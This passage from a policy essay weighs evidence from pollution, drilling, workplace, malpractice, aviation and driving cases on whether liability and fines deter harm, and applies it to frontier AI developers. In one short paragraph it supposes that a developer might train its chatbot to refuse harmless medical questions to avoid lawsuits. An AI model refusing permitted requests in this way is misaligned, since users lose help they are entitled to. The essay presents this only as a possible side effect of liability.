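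Random assignment can also miss part of a law's effect. Levine points out that his method does not measure how the threat of inspection changes workplaces that inspectors never visit. Competition could also distort the results. If a government fined only half of the frontier labs, chosen at random, the other half might speed up or slow down in response. Comparing the two groups would then be a poor way to predict the effect of a fine that applied to every lab.

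No experiment could measure the effect on catastrophes directly. Suppose a safeguard halved a company's annual chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. A one-year trial as large as the California study would see, on average, about four disasters among the 409 companies without the safeguard and two among the 409 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only six frontier developers, there would be about one disaster every 17 years on average, even if none of them had the safeguard.

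A regulator could randomize its checks by using a lottery to choose which of a developer's safety tests a second team repeats or which unreleased models an inspector examines. It could then compare what developers report when they expect a check with what they report when they don't. This would measure honesty rather than safety, but more honest reporting might also improve safety, since the Gujarat plants cut their pollution once their auditors began reporting truthfully.

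## Evidence from pollution, drilling and workplaces

Nobody has run a trial that randomly protects some companies from lawsuits and exposes others. Courts and legislatures sometimes create what economists call a natural experiment by changing the law for some firms but not for similar ones. If the two groups followed the same trend before the change and diverged afterward, the change probably caused the difference. But laws rarely change at random. A state may tighten its rules because accidents are rising, or the firms it covers may have been unusual to begin with.

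### A ruling that protected parent companies

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owners or operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary ran the site and went bankrupt, the agency might pursue its parent company, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent had to pay. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. The other four required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting plant itself.

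Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the seven circuits, where parents gained protection, with plants in the other four, where little changed. Their main estimates compare plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. Toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants, relative to the others, over the five years after the ruling. Releases into air and water, which Superfund cleanups rarely dealt with, did not change measurably. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their ground releases did not change measurably either.

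The affected plants also did less to prevent pollution. Projects that changed the production process to reduce waste, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%, and by more at plants with a publicly traded parent company. Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution.

The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts that the ruling would matter most for subsidiaries that might be unable to pay. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. It was also about three times as large when the parent was close to financial distress, and it was concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks. They caution that these groups of companies differed in other ways too.

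The pollution estimate is uncertain because it depends on the statistical method. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground release. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to 1,000 pounds counts ten times as much as one that goes from 100,000 to 200,000. Poisson regression can handle zeros and follows total pounds more closely. In the simplest version of the analysis, using the same data, it shows a fall of about 5% rather than a rise, with a plausible range from a 27% fall to a 25% rise. That range includes the original result, but it leaves real doubt about whether total pollution rose.

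Capponi and Qu (2025) show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* that Poisson regression can also be far from the best method for data with many zeros and uneven variation. Their own applications include corporate defaults and patents.

The finding about prevention avoids this problem because it is based on whether a plant carried out a project, not on how many pounds it released. It is also closer to the question legislatures have about AI developers, whether liability changes what they do to prevent harm. Its main weakness is that plants in the seven circuits had been doing more prevention before the ruling, so part of the drop in prevention may have been a return to normal. Even so, it supports measures like the clause in SB 1047 that would have let courts disregard a corporate structure designed to escape liability.

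### Dangerous work in small firms

In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected, because the company was worth $32.

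*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) examines whether strict liability reduces toxic spills and whether it moves dangerous work to small firms. American states have their own versions of the Superfund law and adopted different liability rules at different times. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable for cleanup. By 1995, 40 did, and the rest relied on negligence.

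In their 1999 working paper, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability appeared to cut injuries from chemical spills by about half once they modeled each state's decision to adopt it. They modeled that decision because they suspected that states were adopting strict liability in response to serious spills. In simpler comparisons, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states without it, or about 40% more after allowing for fixed differences between states.

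That correction is reliable only if the variables used to predict adoption have no other connection with later injuries. These variables included past spills and past injuries, and a state with many injuries one year is likely to have many the next, whatever its liability rule. The study is therefore weak evidence that strict liability reduces harm. It is better evidence that simple comparisons between states can mislead legislatures. If the states with the most AI incidents are the first to pass strict AI laws, such a comparison will make those laws look harmful.

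The evidence on small firms is also suggestive. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants was not measurably related to injuries. In states with negligence rules, injuries instead rose with the number of larger plants. This pattern is consistent with large companies passing their riskiest work to firms with few assets to lose. But "small" here means a plant with up to 20 employees, which a rich company could own, and no one observed companies transferring the work. In a later version of the study, Austin and Alberini (2001) concluded that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown.

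Large companies can also place risky work in their own subsidiaries. Each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is a correlation, and companies may put more layers between themselves and businesses that already polluted heavily.

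An AI developer could hand off dangerous work to a smaller company, as Allied Chemical did, by licensing its model to a startup that uses it to run risky agents. If only the startup were liable, victims might collect almost nothing. Making the developer liable as well would remove much of the advantage of handing off the work.

### Bonds for oil producers

An oil well that isn't plugged at the end of its life may leak oil and salt water into the groundwater. Plugging a well earns nothing, so a small operator in Texas could pump it until it was no longer profitable, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require a bond or similar financial guarantee from all operators. The amount ranged from $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with 100 or more. If an operator abandons its wells, the company that issued the bond has to pay,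 which gives the issuer a reason to charge risky operators more or turn them away.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how operators responded to the requirement, which took effect at different times for different operators, as each renewed its annual registration. In the working-paper version, he reports that about 5% of producers left the market immediately. These were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output.

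Environmental outcomes improved sharply. Operators left fewer wells for the state to plug, and measures related to groundwater contamination got better. Larger companies with better records took over most of the departing firms' production, although some high-cost production stopped.

Because the renewal dates differed, it is unlikely that some other event caused the exits. The dates are less useful for ruling out other causes of the environmental improvements, which took longer to appear. Rising oil prices in the years after 2002 may have contributed, since an owner is less likely to abandon a well that has become profitable again. Part of the improvement also came from more careful firms replacing careless ones, rather than from careless firms changing their behavior. This distinction doesn't affect the groundwater, but it matters for AI, because the firms that gain from a developer's exit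 may be no more careful than the one that left.

The requirement was also unusually easy to design. Texas knew roughly what plugging a well costs, and a bond issuer could look up how many wells an operator had and whether it had broken the rules before. For an AI catastrophe, an insurer would have to guess at both the cost and the odds. It might also deliberately underprice the risk to win customers, as Trout notes insurers have done in some markets. The Texas requirement is good evidence for requiring financial guarantees against ordinary, foreseeable AI accidents, but much weaker evidence for requiring them against catastrophes.

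### Insurance premiums and deaths at work

Under workers' compensation, American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, usually through insurance. The system resembles strict liability with limits on the damages. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own accident record, so an accident raises its costs for years afterwards. A small employer's premium is closer to the average for its industry, so it saves less by preventing accidents.

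Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, found that more generous benefits, which make each accident more expensive for employers, are associated with fewer deaths at work. They estimated that deaths would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are a better measure than injuries here because generous benefits lead workers to report more injuries and stay off work longer, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

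This study compares states and industries rather than measuring the effect of a sudden change in the law. States that choose generous benefits may also have stronger unions or stricter inspectors, and either could prevent deaths. The figure for a world without workers' compensation is even less certain, because every state in the data had the system. Without it, workers would presumably have sued their employers over injuries or demanded higher wages for dangerous jobs, and both would have restored some of the employers' incentive to improve safety.

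The result still counts against the view that insurance necessarily makes companies careless. Employers seem to have taken more care when their insurers charged them for accidents. But those insurers could identify dangerous employers from thousands of accidents a year, and an insurer of frontier AI developers would have no such record of catastrophes.

### Learning from a neighbor's fine

The studies discussed so far measure how companies respond to their own liability. A fine can also affect companies that did not pay it, because they learn something about the regulator from it. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. State agencies or regional EPA offices could fine a mill that exceeded its limits. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills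 committed 423 violations and received only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate among all mills in the state fell by about two-thirds. Nearly all of this was a general effect across the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The general effect faded to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine.

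The condition pF > b doesn't easily explain these results if F is only the fine. The fines work out to about $2,700 for each of the 423 violations, yet in an average month roughly 98% of mills stayed within their limits. Either a violation saved mills very little, or they feared more than the fine. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator and harsher treatment next time. If AI developers have similar fears, SB 53's fine of $1 million may deter more than its size suggests. But a developer may gain $200 million by skipping a safeguard, far more than a mill could gain from a month of excess pollution.

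The mills reported their own pollution, so a fine might have made them hide it instead of reducing it. To check, Shimshack and Ward compared months when an inspector was present with months when none was. Mills in states with a recent fine reported similar compliance in both, which suggests that they were not lying, though a mill may also behave better during an inspection. A state that begins to issue fines may also be getting tougher in other ways that the data don't record. The sample is small, with 24 fines from only eight of the 23 authorities in the study.

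The study also found that a 1% larger fine went with about 0.11% fewer violations in the following year. As a rough guide, doubling a fine would then cut violations by about 7%. A tenfold increase, such as raising the cap on an AI developer's fine from 10% of its compute cost to 100%, might cut them by about 22%.

The fines in the study ranged from $500 to $600,000. Because the calculation uses logarithms, the step from no fine to $500 counts nearly as much as the step from $500 to $600,000. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger fine from the effect of a regulator's willingness to fine anyone at all. The theory also predicts that fines have little effect until the expected penalty approaches what the company would gain from the violation. Shimshack and Ward cite an earlier study by Stafford in which hazardous waste violations fell after the maximum penalty rose. This suggests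 that a higher maximum can matter, but it doesn't show how high the maximum in an AI law needs to be.

### Naming the violators

Regulators can also make a fine a stronger deterrent by publicizing it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, usually if the penalties were at least about $40,000. Workplaces just above this cutoff had typically behaved no worse than those just below it, but they were much more likely to appear in the local news.

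Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming*. After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers than at the neighbors of workplaces that had narrowly avoided a press release. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

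The cutoff makes this a strong design, because a workplace with a penalty of $39,000 is a good comparison for one with a penalty of $41,000. It provides less evidence about much larger or smaller penalties. The figure of 210 is also uncertain, since it divides the effect of a press release by the small effect that one inspection has on compliance, and a modest error in the inspection estimate would change the answer a lot. OSHA would also still need inspections to find the violations it publicizes.

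Employers took notice of OSHA's press releases, although paper mills had ignored formal warnings. The press releases announced large penalties and reached workers and neighbors as well as managers, so employers may have feared for their reputations, concluded that OSHA had become more active nearby, or both.

News of a fine would spread even faster among frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, their staff move between them, and journalists cover them closely. The first fine under SB 53 would show every developer that California was prepared to use the law, which would raise their estimate of p. But it could not raise F, and SB 53's maximum fine is too small to make a developer pay for the $200 million safeguard, even if a fine were certain. For the safeguard to be worth buying, the publicity would also have to drive away customers or staff.

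### What a frontier developer has in common with a paper mill

Like these companies, AI developers can harm outsiders, and some could not pay for the worst accident they might cause. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a rule that shielded parent companies from liability would matter there, as it did for chemical plants. Akey and Appel's estimates for plants with publicly traded parents were nearly three times those for the whole sample. That is a reason to watch how Anthropic behaves once it has public shareholders, though chemical companies' managers may have had quite different incentives.

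These industries differ from AI development mainly in that their harms were frequent and fairly easy to measure. Mills tested their water every month, and anyone could compare the result with a legal limit. A mill that maintained its equipment rarely exceeded that limit by accident, so managers knew how to comply and could decide whether to. AI developers have no such settled limits for most of their models' dangerous abilities, and a developer that does everything a regulator asks may still release a model that causes harm.

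The gains from carelessness were also smaller. Polluting more saved a mill some money on treatment, but it didn't help the mill permanently take a market from its rivals. None of these studies observed companies in a race like the one Gan models, so their estimates probably overstate how much a modest penalty would change the behavior of a developer near the front of one. The estimates may be a better guide to routine precautions that take little time, such as securing test systems or reporting incidents promptly.

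There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than oil producers in Texas. The state could lose 5% of its producers and still have thousands. If a penalty drove one frontier developer out of business, the industry would lose a large part of its capacity, and the developer's engineers and customers would move to its rivals. Regulators might therefore hesitate to impose such a penalty.

Researchers could do the pollution studies only because the law already required plants to report what they released. Plants also had to report what they had done each year to reduce waste of each chemical, which let Akey and Appel see that prevention had fallen. No comparable public record shows how much compute or staff time each AI developer spends on safety. Without one, a legislature that raised fines on developers would find it difficult to tell whether they had taken more care or only written longer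 reports.

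## Evidence from medicine, medical devices, aircraft and driving

Paper mills and Texas oil operators mostly became cleaner when carelessness cost them more, but the evidence on doctors is less encouraging. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that patients have sued about 31% of American physicians for malpractice, although more than 70% of those suits end without a payment. Malpractice is a kind of negligence, so a doctor who took reasonable care should owe nothing. If the threat of damages makes doctors more careful, care should be safer where they have more to fear from lawsuits, but most studies have not found this.

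### Patients who cannot sue

Nearly every American patient can sue, so researchers rarely see how doctors behave without any threat of liability. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used an exception in the US military, where service members cannot sue over care at military hospitals but their families can.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
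|---|---|---|
| Service member on active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides the law. To account for this, Frakes and Gruber measured how service members' care differed between the two and subtracted the corresponding difference for families and retirees, who can sue in both. They also studied what happened when hospitals on bases closed and service members had to go to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

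The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). By either method, hospital patients received about 5% less care when they couldn't sue. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients, judging by deaths, readmissions and similar outcomes.

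Doctors therefore responded to liability, but much of the response seems to have been defensive medicine, which protects the doctor from a lawsuit without doing the patient much good. Defensive medicine can also mean doing less. Caesareans were about 4% more common at military hospitals than at civilian ones, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, and Gruber takes this as a sign that doctors who fear lawsuits intervene slightly less in births.

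An AI developer could also become defensive, adding disclaimers and training its chatbot to refuse harmless medical questions. These measures would protect the company from lawsuits more than they would protect the public. The company might record some of their cost as safety spending, so a rise in that spending after a new liability law wouldn't prove that its models had become safer.

The military results may not apply to all doctors. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, which changes what they gain from ordering a test. Service members are also healthier than most patients, so fewer of them die, which would make a small effect on deaths hard to detect.

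### Damage caps and hospital injuries

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice awards for losses such as pain and suffering, but not for medical bills or lost wages. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps.

*Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reports that an early draft compared the five states with 26 others and put the increase at 10% to 15% for a broad range of injuries. In a 2018 version, the share of patients with any of the injuries rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 625, but deaths did not clearly increase. The injuries included objects left inside patients after surgery and infections from catheters.

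This result is unusual. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability goes with better care. Some of the studies appear in more than one row of the table below.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no sign that liability improved care | Found at least limited signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
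| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as injuries and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Most hospital deaths result from illness rather than negligence, so care might get worse with little change in the death rate. "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you," Black told Relias Media, a healthcare publisher. He and Zabinski also found that safety declined gradually, so a study covering only the first year or two after a cap could miss the decline.

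Counting studies can also mislead, because a study too small to detect an effect counts as much against deterrence as a large one that shows there isn't any. Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability partly by the number or cost of claims, or by insurance premiums. Bad care leads to more claims, so hospitals with many claims may look dangerous even if the threat of lawsuits makes their doctors more careful.

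The Zabinski and Black result is also open to doubt. Only five states adopted caps, so some other change in those states could explain the rise in injuries. Injuries rose even for types of care that seldom lead to lawsuits, which might mean that standards slipped generally or that liability wasn't the cause. Black suggests that doctors may also have attempted riskier procedures once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Mello and colleagues describe another possible explanation. Doctors worried about lawsuits may admit people who are only slightly ill, and when they stop doing so after a cap, the remaining patients are sicker on average and more likely to have complications.

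Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on changes to malpractice law and conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering awards reduce the use of health care without generally making patients worse off. A hospital association funded their work, and hospitals benefit from caps, but the earlier review reached a similar conclusion about liability as a whole. On balance, caps may slightly increase nonfatal injuries, and the evidence that they cause more deaths is weak.

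### Few claims and flat premiums

Malpractice law gives doctors a weak incentive. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, according to Engstrom, and one in six valid claims wins nothing. A negligent injury therefore leads to a payment about one time in 60, so a court using Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would have to award 60 times the harm. As an illustration, suppose the average injury does $500,000 of harm and a cap cuts the average award by a quarter. The expected payment would be about $8,300 without the cap, and the cap would lower it by only about $2,100. Studies of damage caps therefore test a small change in a penalty that was already far too low, and they provide little evidence about the effect of a large and likely penalty.

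The doctor rarely pays even the $8,300. Unlike a large employer's workers' compensation insurer, a doctor's insurer seldom raises the premium after a claim, because one doctor has too few claims for the insurer to tell carelessness from bad luck. Being sued is still stressful and embarrassing, which may explain why doctors order so many tests even though a lawsuit would cost them so little.

Many patients also sue over care that was not negligent. Like wrongful fines, these suits shrink the difference between what careful and careless doctors can expect. Doctors complain that they do not know what the law requires in a given case, and Sage and Underhill note that doctors often do not know what their state's malpractice law says or when it has changed.

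There is some evidence that a clearer or more demanding standard of care matters more than the size of damages awards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that care may improve when the law starts holding doctors to a higher clinical standard, but found no decline in care when the law capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. This suggests that defining reasonable care for frontier AI developers, whose duties under negligence law are still unsettled, could do more for safety than raising damages.

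Mello and colleagues, as well as Sage and Underhill, favor making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, pay for malpractice. Hospitals often insure themselves or pay premiums that depend on their own claims, and they can change the procedures that lead to mistakes. A frontier developer is more like a hospital than a doctor in these respects. But its incentive to prevent harm would be as weak as a doctor's if its insurer charged every developer a similar premium, or if most victims never found out that its model had harmed them.

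### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also fall on a company that has little control over the risk. Vitek, a small Texas company, made jaw implants that contained Teflon. The implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon but had not designed the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for many permanent implants.

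*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared implants with other medical technologies before and after this surge in suppliers' liability risk. It found a large fall in innovation in implants. Patenting of polymers did not change significantly, which makes sense because the polymer makers sold to many industries and earned very little from implants.

Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from sales to implant makers and has a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $50 million. It expects to lose $500,000 a year in court, so it leaves the market. In principle, the implant makers could pay the supplier an extra $500,000 a year to stay, much as customers in Tsoy's model share the cost of a provider's liability. They could also promise to cover its legal losses, but a company like Vitek can't keep that promise once lawsuits have bankrupted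 it. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer except refuse to sell the Teflon. In AI, a company that sells chips or rents out computers is in a similar position if it cannot see what its customers do with them. A model developer has much more control, since it decides how to train and test the model and can often watch how customers use it. But if it had to pay for any harm a small medical startup caused with its model, it might stop selling to medical startups, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers.

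Evidence from obstetric care gives some support for making each party pay only for its own part in the harm. When several defendants are responsible for an injury, many states have traditionally let the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them, usually the one with the most money. Some states have since limited what a defendant owes to its share of the fault. Of nine results on how such limits affect the quality of obstetric care, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six improvements, three with no clear effect and none that got worse, possibly because a careless doctor can no longer count on the hospital to pay. But victims lose compensation if the party most at fault has no money, as Vitek's patients would have.

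Lawsuits against a device maker can also affect its competitors. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), a later study of leading medical device companies, found that both the companies facing lawsuits and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device. Patenting did not slow either, so the companies apparently kept inventing but brought less to market.

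Neither study shows whether patients were better or worse off. A new implant may save lives or it may fail like Vitek's, and fewer launches would be a benefit if companies held back mainly their riskiest products. In frontier AI, supporters of liability want, among other things, developers to be more cautious about releases while research continues. That caution would do less to reduce the dangers of models that developers use internally.

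### Pilots, old planes and homebuilt ones

Making a manufacturer pay for accidents can also make its customers less careful. Until 1994, people injured in small-plane crashes, or their families, could often sue the manufacturer even if the plane was decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most of these claims once a plane was 18 years old.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to estimate the law's effect on accidents. The end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the chance of an accident, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturers had built these planes long before and could no longer change them, so the improvement had to come from owners and pilots. Much of it came from flying modestly less, which prevents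 accidents but also loses the benefits of those flights.

Pilots responded even though they already had a strong reason not to crash. A business that uses an AI agent usually risks money or other people's safety rather than its managers' lives, so it might become more careless than a pilot if it knew the developer would pay.

The law left manufacturers liable for a new plane's first 18 years, so the result doesn't support freeing them from liability altogether. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a dollar of damages 18 years away is worth only about 18 cents today, so the exemption took away little of the reason to design new planes well. An AI developer can also update or shut down a model that runs on its own computers, which gives it more control than a manufacturer has over an old plane. Developers have less control over open models, which makes those models more like old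 planes.

Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability costs for small planes rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase. Owners kept flying their old planes, and the paper estimates that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and deaths.

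Liability probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sales, since a deep recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s would also have put off buyers. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to AI. If liability made the best-protected models much more expensive, some users would switch to older ones, or to free models whose safeguards they can remove. Liability would then make the leading developers' models safer but shift risky uses to less protected ones. This danger is smaller if the most serious harms require a model that only the leading developers can build.

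When both a developer and its customer can reduce a risk, splitting the damages between them may give neither enough reason to do so. Suppose an AI agent might cause $1 million of harm to outsiders. The developer could lower the chance by 5 percentage points with a $30,000 safeguard, and the customer could lower it by another 5 points with $30,000 of supervision. Each precaution prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so both are worthwhile. But if each company pays half of the damages, each saves only $25,000 by taking its precaution, so neither spends the $30,000.

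A better rule would make the customer pay for everything if it failed to supervise the agent, and the developer pay for everything otherwise. The customer would then supervise the agent to avoid paying, and the developer would install the safeguard because it would save the full $50,000. A court would have to decide whether the customer supervised the agent properly, which would be easier if the developer or the customer had to keep records of what the agent did and who approved it.

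### Drivers under no-fault laws

Ordinarily, a driver who causes a crash owes damages to the people he injures. Under no-fault laws, each driver's own insurer pays for his injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the law limits his right to sue. A careless driver therefore pays for less of the harm he does to others.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined traffic deaths in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws or made insurance compulsory. In the working-paper version, they estimated that the reduction in drivers' liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. NBER's summary of the research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%.

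Cohen and Dehejia also found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers had insurance. States with many insured drivers may have safer or more dangerous roads for other reasons, so they estimated the effect using outside influences on insurance coverage, such as changes in the law. Like Alberini and Austin's correction, this method can mislead, for instance if states that changed their insurance laws were also changing speed limits or drunk-driving laws.

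Engstrom writes that nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect of no-fault laws on deaths have produced mixed evidence. Some studies found a marked increase in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which went further than American states in replacing lawsuits with insurance. Others used American data and found no effect. The 6% estimate is therefore unsettled and is one of the more pessimistic serious estimates for the United States.

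Some further evidence suggests that more insurance makes drivers less careful. Many states set a minimum amount of insurance that drivers must buy, and *On the Road Again* found that increases in these minimums between 1982 and 2006 were associated with higher rates of traffic deaths. Insured drivers still have reason to be careful because, as Mello and colleagues note, causing a crash usually raises a driver's premium. If the findings are right, the prospect of higher premiums did not fully replace the incentive that insurance took away.

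Even if the 6% figure is right, drivers must take most of their care for reasons other than the fear of a civil lawsuit. They don't want to die, and they may lose their license or go to prison if they drive dangerously. AI executives have weaker personal reasons to avoid most of the accidents their companies might cause, so liability could matter more to them. They would share the danger in a catastrophe that might kill everyone, as drivers do in a crash. But the findings on no-fault laws give some reason to think that people who share a danger still take more care when they must also pay for harm to others.

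## Manager surveys and company cases after large penalties

Data on injuries and pollution can show that companies changed after a penalty, but not what their managers were thinking, so some researchers have surveyed managers. After a disaster, investigators may also obtain internal emails and budgets that no survey would reveal.

### What managers remember

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, examined whether news of a severe penalty changes what other companies do. They picked eight pollution cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a vice president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month jail sentence for letting metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers then phoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at plants in the same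 industry and state. Officials at 233 plants, 80% of those approached, took part, and most of the plants had fewer than 100 employees.

Only 42% of the officials recognized the case from their own industry. But 89% could recall at least one fine against another company, and 63% said such news had led their own plant to act. Most often the plant had reviewed its existing environmental programs (57%). About a third had changed their monitoring, and 32% had bought new equipment.

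The officials knew little about the size of fines. Among those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Their median estimate of the chance that such a violator would be caught was 70%. Officials who thought a fine more likely, or who expected a larger one, were not measurably more likely to have acted. These results fit poorly with the condition pF > b, under which both should matter. The only fear associated with action was that penalties might close a plant, and that result came mostly from the electroplaters.

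Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of these plants already meant to obey the law. News of a penalty reminded them to check their own compliance and reassured them that rivals who cheated would be punished. This reassurance could matter a good deal in AI, where a developer may skip a precaution mainly because it suspects that others are skipping it.

The survey relied on officials' unverified accounts of their own plants' conduct. The researchers argue that officials trying to impress an interviewer would have claimed more than a review of existing programs. That is reasonable, though nearly a third did claim to have bought equipment. The survey also asked whether officials had "ever" responded to a penalty elsewhere, and the researchers roughly estimate that only 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case in the study. Officials estimated the risk to a hypothetical violator, so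 their answers may not reflect the risk they saw for themselves. By 2000, American environmental enforcement was more than 25 years old. AI developers have had no time to form similar compliance habits, so the first penalties may affect them more.

Other work by the same team suggests that steady enforcement matters more than dramatic cases. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical plants and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered most.

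A later survey, *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to increases in the size and the likelihood of a fine, much as Becker's theory predicts. The two surveys may be compatible, because managers in the later one were given the size and likelihood of the fine, whereas most officials in the earlier one did not know them. Frontier developers employ lawyers who read AI bills, so they are probably more like the managers in the later survey.

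### Whether bad publicity adds to the fine

A company that harms people may lose customers and investors as well as paying a fine. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used share prices to measure this extra loss. They examined 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Over the two days around the first press report of an allegation, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.69% relative to what the market's movements would predict, or $169 million for a company worth $10 billion. Any part of that loss beyond what investors expect the company to pay in fines, damages and cleanup is the cost of a damaged reputation.

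Karpoff and colleagues found that companies' share-price losses were about the same size as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputational damage. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data. A few companies can still have large reputational losses when the average is near zero, and share-price studies don't cover private companies.

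For financial fraud, by contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* estimates that companies caught inflating their accounts lose more than 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. The likely reason is that investors, customers and suppliers have to deal with the company again and will demand better terms if they no longer trust it, whereas people who live downstream from a polluting factory usually buy nothing from it.

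A legislature could reasonably expect the loss of customers to provide some of the deterrence of a fine when a chatbot misleads the businesses that pay for it, but not when the victims are people who aren't customers. A break-in by an AI agent falls between these cases because the victims are outsiders, but customers who run the same agent on their own systems have reason to worry.

### BP, from a refinery to an oil well

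Individual cases can show how a penalty worked or failed inside a company, but they can't be used to estimate the average effect of penalties. BP and Boeing drew attention because they had disasters, whereas an accident that a fine prevented can't be investigated.

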